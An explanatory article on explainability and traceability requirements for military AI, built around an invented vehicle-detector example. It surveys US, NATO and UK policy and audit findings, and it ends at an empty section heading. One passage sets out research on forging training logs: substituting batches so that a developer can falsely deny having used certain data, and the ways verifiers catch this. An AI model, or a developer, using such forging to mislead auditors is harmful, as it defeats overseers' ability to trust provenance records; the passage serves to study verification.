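# Explainability requirements for military AI, and why a finished model does not reveal how it was engineered

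## How an AI model is made and what explaining it can mean

Explainability requirements for military AI are rules and principles under which defence ministries, and the bodies that oversee them, expect people to be able to understand the AI systems that armed forces use. Many of these requirements cover not only how a system behaves but also the data its developers used, the design procedures they followed and the documents they kept. Much of this AI comes from machine learning, in which developers produce software by training it on examples, and the finished model contains little information about how it was made. People who ask for an explanation of such a model also want different things, and "explainability" covers several of them.

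In an invented example, a defence ministry buys a detector, a program that marks armoured vehicles in drone imagery. The contractor built it by downloading an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, and training it further on 40,000 images in which people had marked the vehicles. The detector passes its acceptance tests and enters service. A year later, it marks a school bus as an armoured vehicle.

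### From raw data to a system in service

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, describes machine learning as a process that lets a model learn a procedure from a large number of examples, with correction when its outputs are wrong. Developers apply this process instead of designing a procedure for calculating the best answer themselves.

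The models that matter most here are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as passing information through layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength, or weight. In a model that processes images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces or objects. These patterns emerge as training adjusts the weights, and nobody writes them into the model by hand.

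Developers begin by collecting data, removing duplicates and damaged files, filtering out what they do not want and converting the rest to a common format. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) points out that whoever assembles a dataset either chooses how to sample and label it or implicitly accepts choices that somebody else made earlier. If the contractor bought its images from an archive of military exercises, it also accepted the photographers' decisions about where to point the camera, and exercise areas contain many tanks and very few school buses.

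Annotators then label the data by drawing a box around each vehicle and giving it a category, following written instructions if the contractor supplied any. Somebody has to decide whether a burnt-out hull, an armoured ambulance, or a tank with only its turret showing counts as an "armoured vehicle", and those decisions define the category for training.

The developers also choose the type of network, the measure of error, and the settings that govern training, called hyperparameters. A contractor that starts from an existing model inherits most of the network's design along with its weights.

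Training then sets the weights. Write w for the whole list of weights, x for an image, y for its label and f(x; w) for the model's output. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between output and label into a single number, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over all n training images small:

L(w) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

At each step the training program calculates the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a short distance the other way:

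new w = old w − η × (gradient of L at old w)

The learning rate η is a hyperparameter that controls the size of the step. Suppose the model is shown a picture of a tank and gives the correct label, "armoured vehicle", a probability of only 0.2. A common loss function takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. If later steps raise the probability to 0.6, the loss on that picture falls to about 0.51. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time. With batches of 40, one pass through the contractor's images takes 1,000 steps, and developers usually make many passes.

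*AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a plan for machine learning at a US physics laboratory, says that training continues until the model's predictions match the data "well enough", so a person has to decide when to stop, either directly or by writing a rule. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) notes that training a deep network finds local minima, which are low points in the loss that may not be the lowest. The starting weights and the order of the images can therefore affect which minimum a training run reaches.

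Two organisations trained the detector. The original developer did the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. For leading general-purpose models, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The contractor then did the fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning uses the same step-by-step adjustment but starts from the weights that pre-training produced. The Department of Defense says computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of parameters, nearly all of them weights, and warns its testers that the parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem the model is meant to solve.

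Developers test a model by measuring its errors on images held back from training. They have to choose the error measure and the kinds of scene to test. If a detector finds 95 per cent of the tanks in a desert test set, that result does not show how often it would raise false alarms in a suburb.

To turn a model into a usable system, the contractor connects it to a video feed, adds software that crops and resizes the pictures, sets a threshold above which a score becomes an alert, and builds a display for the operator (the person who uses the output in the field). *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) is about software that AI agents help to build, but one of its premises also applies here: a system's behaviour depends on its source code, model version, configuration and environment together, and the last three can change while the source code stays the same. If someone lowered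 the alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 before the school bus drove past, that change may account for the alert, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

After a model enters service, developers watch for falling accuracy or unfamiliar inputs, then retrain or adjust it. For this reason, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes buying machine learning as more like paying for a continuing service than buying a finished product. The ministry's detector may have had several updates in its first year, so anyone explaining the alert must first establish which version produced it.

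### Three questions that people run together

A person who asks for an explanation of the school-bus alert could be asking why the system gave this output, how it works inside, or how its makers built it.

*Explainability* is the degree to which people can obtain a correct and usable account of why a system produced an output. *Interpretability* is understanding of the model's internal workings, whether the designers made those workings simple from the start or researchers studied them afterwards. *Traceability* is the ability to follow a system back through its data, design decisions, tests and the people responsible. It includes provenance, which covers where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it along the way, but it also covers why the system and its parts exist. One engineering definition that Azarang quotes concerns how far each element of a product "establishes its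 reason for existing". *Outlining Traceability* (2021) likewise requires people to establish how a system came into being and for what purpose, as well as how it worked.

Official and academic usage is less consistent. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, interpretability concerns why, and transparency covers design decisions and training data. NIST is revising the framework, according to *Measure*, a page of its online guidance. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, links interpretability to operators' grasp of how a model functions and why it decided as it did, and explainability to a sufficient technical understanding of how it arrives at decisions. Specialists also confuse the terms. The chapter *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026)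 originally gave a definition of interpretability as its definition of explainability, according to a footnote added after publication. A contract that demands "explainability" without defining it could oblige a supplier to deliver a highlighted image, a study of the network or a set of design documents.

Having one of these does not provide the others. A heat map, an image that highlights the regions with most influence on the output, might highlight the long flat roof of the bus. That would help explain the alert, but not how the network combines roof and outline into a score, or why training gave roofs so much influence. Researchers might then find a group of nodes that responds to long rectangular shapes. They would have learned something about the mechanism, but would still not know whether the contractor ever had pictures of buses. If the contractor then handed over its files and none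 of the 40,000 images contained a bus, the mistake would be less surprising. But the files alone would not prove that the missing buses caused this alert, since sun glare or the lowered threshold might have done so.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) make a related distinction between two kinds of explanation. An Attribute explanation describes how a model used the features of an input to reach its answer. A Model explanation also describes how training data and background knowledge produced the model. In their example, an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which features misled it, and would also want the Model explanation because it may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake and how to fix it. Sheh and Monteath find that explainable AI researchers have largely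 forgotten Model explanations. Even a Model explanation does not provide full traceability, because it can connect an error to the training images without identifying who selected them or why.

The same paper points out that one could print every weight and intermediate value in a network. The printout would accurately record the computation but, for anything but a trivial problem, would be useless to a reader. An explanation can therefore fail because it is unusable or because it is plausible but wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output.

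### Materials, procedure and rationale

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that the simplest way to understand a technology is to learn what its designers meant it to do, how they designed it to do that, and why they chose that design over others. For a trained model, the "how" and "why" suggest dividing the engineering process into three layers.

The materials are the base model, the 40,000 images and their labels, and the code. The procedure is what the developers did with them, including the order of the steps, the settings and any restarts. If a training run crashed and an engineer resumed it from a saved copy with a lower learning rate, that is part of the procedure. So is the fact that the contractor trained a dozen versions and delivered the ninth. The rationale is why the developers made these choices.

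Suppose the contractor's training set contains no night-time images. An inspector with the materials can see the gap, and with a log of the procedure can also see that a script deleted 3,000 night images on a particular date. The inspector still cannot tell whether the engineers removed them because annotators could not agree on the labels or because the test score went up without them. The reason matters because unreliable labels indicate a limit that the contractor should have told operators about, while deleting images to raise the score makes the score less trustworthy.

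The layers also differ in how hard they are to keep. A developer can store copies of files, and software can record settings automatically, but reasons are kept only if somebody states them. The *development record* is whatever data, code, settings, logs, test results and stated reasons the developers kept from all three layers while they built the model. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), shows how much such a record might need to hold. It separates outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision, from process-based ones, which demonstrate good practice across design and use. For data alone, process-based explanations cover where the data came from, how it was collected, who helped choose it, how third-party data was vetted, and how the developers divided the data between training and testing. The ICO wrote for people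 affected by civilian decisions, but a ministry buying a detector could ask its contractor about every one of these points.

### Who is asking

In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) find no universally applicable definition of explainability in the literature. They propose treating an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. On that view, whether the ministry has "an explanation" of the school-bus alert depends on who needs it.

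| Person | What they would want to know about the detector | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I believe this alert? What in the image set it off, and how often is the detector wrong in streets like this one? | Explainability, with test results |
| Tester | Where else will it fail? Did any test images also appear in training? What has changed since the last test? | All three, but chiefly traceability |
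| Lawyer | Who approved the detector for this use, on what evidence, and what limits did the contractor disclose? | Traceability, especially the rationale |
| Investigator | Which version ran, with which settings? Did missing data, bad labels, an update or tampering cause the error? | All three |

How deeply each person must understand an AI system is disputed. Marijan asks whether a commander needs to know how every node of the system connects, and argues that uses close to the application of force call for stricter standards than uses such as recruitment. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot surprises its user, a plausible explanation may work better than the true one, and they require the true reason only for forensic and compliance work. This division suits drone operators poorly, because an operator may act on a plausible but false reason for an alert and cause harm before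 an investigator gets the true one.

### How conventional software compares

If programmers had written the detector by hand, investigators might find a line of code that flags any flat-roofed vehicle longer than six metres, see why it flagged a bus, and look up the requirement that the line was meant to satisfy. From a tester's point of view, the Department of Defense regards hand-written AI as "just software", because people can read both the program and the method it implements. According to Kroll, a well-run software project leaves behind formal requirements, peer-reviewed design documents, technical specifications, and tests, which are often the most up-to-date documentation.

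Conventional software and machine learning have much the same weakness when it comes to showing the reasons for design choices. Kroll also observes that poorly documented development is remarkably common, and that popular fast-moving methods discourage developers from thinking hard about the consequences of their requirements. Code that sets a threshold of six metres seldom shows why the programmers did not choose seven. The larger difference is that a reader can follow the logic of hand-written code without knowing its history.

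Kroll goes further, denying that any system is wholly inscrutable. He argues that whoever fields a system has judged it fit for a purpose and must have had grounds for that judgement. He therefore wants policy to require organisations to disclose their assumptions, their choices and their findings that the system is adequate, instead of explaining each behaviour. The argument is strong where one organisation controls the whole process, but weaker for the ministry's detector, because the contractor can disclose only its own reasons. The contractor may never have known why the original developer chose the data for the base model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

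## What military rules ask for, and who asks

The ministry can get its contractor's files only if a rule or a contract requires someone to keep them and hand them over. Several armed forces now have rules on this subject, which differ in whether they cover a system's outputs, its development or both.

### The American "traceable" principle

In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, recommended five ethical principles for military AI in its *AI Principles*. The third was that AI should be "traceable". The Board wanted an "AI engineering discipline" advanced enough for technical experts to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it. That understanding was to include "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

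Nearly all of this concerns the development process. "Data sources" covers the materials that went into a model, and "design procedure" covers what the developers did with them. The principle does not mention the rationale separately, so it is covered only if the documentation includes it. The principle also does not require an explanation of any single output.

The phrase "engineering discipline" also requires competence. A ministry that received perfect records from its contractor but employed nobody able to read them would still fall short of the 2019 principle.

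The Board's practical suggestions were broader than its wording. It suggested datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which summarise a model and its limits. It also suggested probing systems with hypothetical cases, holding reviews after operations and keeping access logs. A tester could probe the detector by changing only the roof of the bus in the picture and checking whether the alert disappears. This tests the detector's outputs, while an access log helps an investigator who suspects tampering.

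The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020, with some changes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, reprints the adopted text. The 2019 principle set a standard for the department's engineering as a whole, while the adopted one covers how the department develops and deploys its AI capabilities. The adopted version also changes "should" to "will" and requires "relevant personnel", rather than "technical experts", to understand those capabilities.

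"Relevant personnel" can include commanders, operators and lawyers, whom the 2019 wording left out. But the principle does not define who is relevant or how much understanding is "appropriate" for each person. A programme office could decide that one engineer and one tester are relevant and that everybody else needs only a training course. The Board's version was narrower but easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether an organisation's technical experts know where its training data came from.

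The Board also expected the principles to conflict, noting that some may override others depending on context and that they will apply differently to different uses. A programme manager who gives up some traceability for reliability could therefore cite the Board's document to justify the decision.

### What the weapons directive adds

Directive 3000.09 is a US defence department policy that every part of the department must follow. It requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several groups from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

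The directive's main clause on explainability concerns design and requires the technologies and data sources in a weapon to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Under this wording, somebody in the department must be able to explain the technology and the data, but the weapon need not produce an explanation with each output. A heat map would not satisfy the part about data sources, but an account of where the 40,000 training images came from would help. The required degree of transparency depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by an unauthorised party, so a missile's seeker needs more transparency than a device that can only jam a radio.

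Another clause requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which ones the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator would then know that the detector was running and how to stop it, but the interface could meet all these conditions without showing why the detector had marked the bus.

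The directive also creates a need for records in its passage on modified weapons, which does not mention explainability. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. Applying that test requires a reliable account of what changed. Retraining makes the test harder to apply because a contractor can alter every weight in a network without changing its code or design. Officials might then disagree about whether the result is the same algorithm or a new weapon.

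The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An American equivalent of the detector, running on an unarmed surveillance drone, would probably fall outside it, even if commanders routinely sent strike aircraft to the places it marked. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes to close this gap by treating the "kill chain", the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Until the department does so, such software is subject to the general AI principles, with their softer requirement of an "appropriate understanding", but not to the directive's specific design clauses.

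The drafters recognised that principles alone give testers little to measure. They told the research and engineering office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads AI policy across the department, to write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. A traceability requirement might oblige a contractor to name the source of every training image, or to rebuild a delivered model from its stored files within a set margin of error.

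### NATO, Britain and the international texts

NATO's members agreed a similar principle in the alliance's AI strategy of October 2021 and kept it in the 2024 revision. Under "explainability and traceability", AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and either NATO or individual countries are to verify and validate them. Explainability and traceability need different evidence, and a country could point to either an understandable display or a well-kept archive as proof that it complies. The commitment is political, and NATO cannot penalise a country that neglects it.

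Britain's Ministry of Defence chose the broader word "understanding" for the equivalent principle in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and developers must build the means of understanding into the design. The American principle does not explicitly mention outputs. In November 2024, the ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that turns the ministry's principles into internal instructions. It therefore applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts.

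In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It repeats the American list almost exactly, calling for methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be open to audit by relevant defence personnel. The declaration is not legally binding, but dozens of countries have endorsed it.

The Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a *Blueprint for Action* in September 2024. Under the *Blueprint*, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. This is closer to the operator's question than the American text is, although tracing an output to its causes may still lead back to the training data. The *Blueprint* does not bind the countries that endorsed it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its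 first resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirms that international law applies at every stage of a system's life. Such resolutions are recommendations, but they can restate obligations that already bind states through treaties.

| Text | Main subject | Who is to understand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Process | Technical experts | Advice |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | Process | Relevant personnel | Department policy |
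| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Technology, data sources and operator controls | Relevant personnel; trained operators | Department policy, with senior approval for some weapons |
| NATO principle, 2021 and 2024 | Systems in general, with review procedures | Not specified | Political commitment |
| British principle, 2022, and JSP 936, 2024 | Systems and their outputs | Relevant individuals | Ministry policy |
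| Political Declaration, 2023 | Process | Relevant defence personnel | Political commitment |
| REAIM *Blueprint*, 2024 | Outputs and their tracing | Relevant personnel | Political commitment |

None of these principles requires anyone to know what a network's nodes compute. An official could read "understanding of the technology" as requiring that, or as requiring only a general grasp of how neural networks behave. Most of the texts rely on the words "appropriate" and "relevant". This sensibly lets one principle cover both a payroll program and a missile, but it leaves whoever writes the contract or the test plan to set the standard.

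### Who wants the information, and why

Commanders are responsible for using a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an adapting enemy and stay within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. A commander therefore needs to know the conditions under which the system is dependable. Test results provide most of this information, but the development record can reveal conditions that nobody tested. For example, a commander planning a night raid would want to know if the contractor had removed all night-time images from the training data.

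The same directive requires testers to notice when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for more testing. They depend on the supplier to report the changes. Without that report, a tester comparing this month's detector with last month's may see only that false alarms have risen in towns, and must then work out whether the model, the threshold, the camera or the towns changed.

Lawyers get involved earlier. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 gives the department's General Counsel a role in coordinating those reviews for autonomous weapons. A legal reviewer would ask what the contractor had shown about the detector's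 ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and evidence from version nine of the detector may not hold for version ten.

Accident investigators arrive last and have the least control over which records exist, since they can examine only what others chose to keep. If the contractor installed an update the next morning and overwrote the exact model that marked the bus, investigators cannot examine that model. Their needs are the best argument for deciding which records to keep before a system enters service, when no one yet knows which details will matter.

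Legislators mostly want to know whether a department follows its own rules. A Senate report accompanying the defence bill for 2025 led the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, to publish the review *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. Representative Don Bacon raised a related concern about accountability at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Legislators seldom need to see a heat map, but they may well ask how many systems exist, who approved them and what went wrong.

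Allies that buy American systems or fight alongside them have to rely on what the seller discloses. Directive 3000.09 makes sales and transfers of autonomous weapons subject to existing rules on technology security and disclosure to foreigners. An allied ministry that asks where a detector's training data came from may therefore be asking for information those rules protect. The Defense Innovation Board included representatives of partner countries in one of its working groups, so those countries could at least raise their concerns while the principles were being developed.

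The Defense Innovation Board listed public trust as an aim alongside trust within the armed forces. But members of the public are not "relevant personnel", and the principles give them no right to see any file. They learn about military AI indirectly, through legislators, auditors, courts and journalists.

The department also had its own reason for making AI understandable. According to GAO, the department reasoned in its 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* that responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes hesitation and leads the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument is persuasive to a department in a hurry, but it is weak support for record-keeping. If soldiers already trust the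 detector, adoption is no reason to keep its old versions. An investigator would still need them, perhaps even more, because people who trust a system may check it less.

### The American change of course in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the defence department, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, the Pentagon's third in four years for accelerating AI. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the six-page document does not mention ethical use and casts suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. The department kept the term "Responsible AI" but, according to GAO's summary, redefined it as using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

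Under this definition, a model could count as responsible even if nobody in the department knew where its training data came from. The older principles concerned what the armed forces knew about a system, whereas the new definition concerns what a supplier may forbid them to do with it.

The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless a statute imposes it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* (2026). The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, as are most of the documentation rules that follow from them. On a plain reading, the board could waive a programme's duty to document its training data if the paperwork delayed delivery. It could not waive an act of Congress or the law of war. Legislators who want development records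 to survive a change of leadership would therefore have to require them by statute.

President Trump went further on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance. The new policy's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law, but does not list explainability or traceability.

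The memorandum's definitions show how far the four qualities could substitute for the missing ones. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. Testers can measure both from outside the system. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. A crew can therefore control a detector without understanding it, for example by switching it off when they notice false alarms.

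Steerability, "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, comes closest to requiring knowledge of the model's internals. But engineers can shape behaviour without knowing how the change works. The contractor could add 2,000 pictures of buses to the training set, fine-tune the detector again and correct the error without knowing which parts of the network had changed their function.

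A government lawyer could still find a basis in NSPM-11 for requesting development records. The memorandum's definition of AI security covers the whole "AI technology stack", including data pipelines and labelling systems, from design through deployment. An agency might therefore ask a supplier where its images came from to rule out sabotage. This would only partly serve traceability, because a security reviewer looks for data that an enemy altered and would pass a training set that lacked school buses if no one had tampered with it.

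The clause that most directly affects records covers changes to systems. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" a system on which American forces depend, or disable it, degrade it or prevent its use. If the detector's supplier plans an update that replaces the weights, the government must know about it and approve it first, provided that the update counts as material. The memorandum does not define "material".

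To enforce the clause, officials need to identify the approved version and compare later ones with it. If the government holds a copy of the weights, an engineer can do this in seconds by computing a short digital fingerprint of each file. If the model runs on the supplier's own computers, officials may have to rely on the supplier's word. Either way, the resulting record begins on the day of purchase, so it does not cover the pre-training, the labels or the deleted night-time images.

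The policy also directs agency heads to terminate contracts, within the limits of the law, with companies that repeatedly act against the four pillars, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. A supplier that slips unapproved changes into a model therefore risks losing its contracts, but keeping poor training records does not breach the assurance pillar. The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce these terms in court.

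NSPM-11 did not repeal the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09, but it ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a yearly review after that. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's four pillars. The phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" would not conflict with those pillars, but they do not require the drafters to keep it.

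The memorandum leaves much of the remaining detail to procurement and testing officials. It gave departments 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The defence and intelligence chiefs had the same period to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, including ways to check that a system in service still matches what the government approved. Those methods could yet require a lot of documentation, because testers need a description of the approved system to compare it with.

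### How far the department follows its own rules

In February 2026, officials told GAO that parts of the department had reported 378 AI use cases. One of the best known is Maven, which has detected and identified objects in imagery and video since 2017. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the officials thought the real total was probably higher and were seeking more information. A department without a full list of its AI systems cannot know whether each one has a development record.

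The 2022 *Pathway* divided the department's responsible AI work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", many of them meant to produce the tools and processes for applying the ethical principles. Oliverio reports that 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. Just under 55 per cent were therefore complete. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the department had planned to reach 56 per cent in the fiscal year 2024, 76 per cent in 2025 and 84 per cent in 2026. On those figures, it had not yet met its 2024 target. The article adds that the CDAO counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether responsible AI was being adopted. For example, the count would rise when an office finished writing a documentation template, even if no contractor ever filled one in.

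Staffing explains some of the delay. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, which supports this work, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the division was being reorganised. The CDAO also lost its direct access to the department's top leadership in August 2025, when it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

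A small central office would matter less if the armed services coordinated well, because they do most of the work. According to GAO, the CDAO issues guidance and the services and agencies carry it out. The Responsible AI Working Council, where they were supposed to discuss problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing tasks, including guidance on generative AI. Four of the organisations GAO questioned said collaboration could have helped with difficulties they met during the pause. Even after meetings resumed, the council had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

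GAO also looked at individual projects. Between June and August 2025, it surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use case. The projects included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage, as Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes. EconoTimes gives the results:

| Question about the selected project | Answers from the ten organisations |
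|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs in service? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body, or begun to? | Nine had |

Comparing the last row with the others shows that nearly every organisation had a committee or was forming one, but four of the ten had no matching requirement in the project itself. A contractor builds what the requirements specify, so a committee that meets after the contract is signed may want to review records that the government never bought.

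These answers are only indirect evidence about traceability. The tenets are six broad priorities from a 2021 memorandum, such as governance and staff training, and they differ from the five ethical principles. Whether a project had a matching requirement does not establish whether it kept good records of its data. GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common the problems are. Most of the answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, so they describe projects run while the department's leadership still officially promoted the older idea of responsible AI.

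GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed, and both recommendations were still open in late October 2026. In a separate review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that the defence department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from past purchases, including which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. An official drafting a new contract for a detector may therefore have no easy way to learn which wording, if any, obtained the training records last time.

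## Why the finished model does not show how it was made

If a ministry failed to buy the training records, its engineers generally cannot reconstruct the contractor's work from the detector's weights. Training calculates the weights from data and settings, but different data can produce the same weights, and the developers' reasons for their choices are never part of the calculation.

### Different data, same weights

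The smallest case has a single weight. Suppose a developer wants to predict y from x with the formula y = wx, and chooses the w that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The answer is:

w = Σxy / Σx²

If the data are (1, 2) and (2, 4), then Σxy = 2 + 8 = 10 and Σx² = 1 + 4 = 5, so w = 10/5 = 2. If the data are (1, 0) and (2, 5), then Σxy = 0 + 10 = 10 and Σx² is still 5, so w is 2 again. The model fits the first dataset perfectly, but in the second it misses (1, 0) by 2 and (2, 5) by 1. Someone who receives only the number 2 cannot work out which points the developer used, because infinitely many other datasets give the same answer.

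Copies of the model saved during training would not show which dataset the developer used. If the developer finds w by gradient descent, the data affect each step only through the average gradient, which is 5w − 10 for both datasets. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, both runs pass through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 as they approach 2.

A neural network has millions of weights, so an exact match is much harder to arrange. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, found a way to come close. They were studying how a model's owner could prove that it no longer depends on certain data, for example after a person withdraws consent. The owner might submit a log of the weights after each training step and the batch of examples used in that step. A verifier would recalculate the steps and accept the log if each result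 was within a small distance of the recorded weights, since different computers give slightly different results.

Thudi and colleagues defeated this check with a method they called forging, which keeps the recorded weights and replaces the batches. For each step that used the unwanted example, the forger draws many random batches from the remaining data, calculates the weights each would have produced, and keeps the batch that comes closest to the recorded weights. In a test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the substitute steps produced weights at a distance of only about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded ones.

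Larger batches made forging much easier because the variance of a batch's average gradient falls in proportion to 1/b, where b is the number of examples in the batch. Two large batches from the same source therefore move the weights in nearly the same direction. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can stand in for another from the same source approaches 1 as b grows without limit.

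If the contractor had used one tank photograph without permission, it could submit a log that replaces it with other photographs at every step, and the delivered weights would fit both the true and false logs within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) turned the same idea into a practical way for owners to deny that a particular record was in their training data. But the proof assumes that both datasets come from the same source, so it does not establish that a contractor could pass off a set of daytime images as one that included night-time images.

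*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, later challenged the forging result by requiring an exact match instead of a close one. It set out conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced a given training step. These conditions held at every saved checkpoint the researchers sampled, including ones that the earlier method classed as forgeable. The researchers also found that small mismatches grew into noticeably different models during further training.

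In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues thought that requiring an exact match was too strict, because a verifier may not have the original hardware. They measured how much honest recalculations differ and compared those differences with a forger's errors. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in a third, less precise format. Replacing one image in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. In the least precise format, some of those forgeries had errors no larger than the honest differences.

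The verifier's tolerance is difficult to set. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier whose own repeated runs differ by about 10⁻⁸. A log from an honest developer using another type of processor could differ by 10⁻⁶, so this verifier would wrongly reject it. A looser tolerance would accept the honest log but make forgery easier.

The same paper proves that exact forging is impossible for a fully connected network that trains on one example at a time, because no two labelled examples give the same gradient. With larger batches and a small enough first layer, infinitely many alternative batches give exactly the same gradient. However, the alternative images may have pixel values outside the range an image file allows, and nobody has an efficient way to find valid ones. Using a different method, *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) reaches the compatible result that the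 share of possible data points that can imitate a given step shrinks rapidly as the tolerance tightens. A forger would therefore need unusual data, which a statistical test could detect.

These results make it harder to pass off a false log as real, but they do not help someone who has no log. Each test compares one set of weights with the next and with the batch that supposedly connects them. The ministry has only the final weights, so it cannot recalculate any step. The results are therefore a good argument for keeping detailed logs, which some proofs that a training run took place also rely on.

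### The same recipe, different weights

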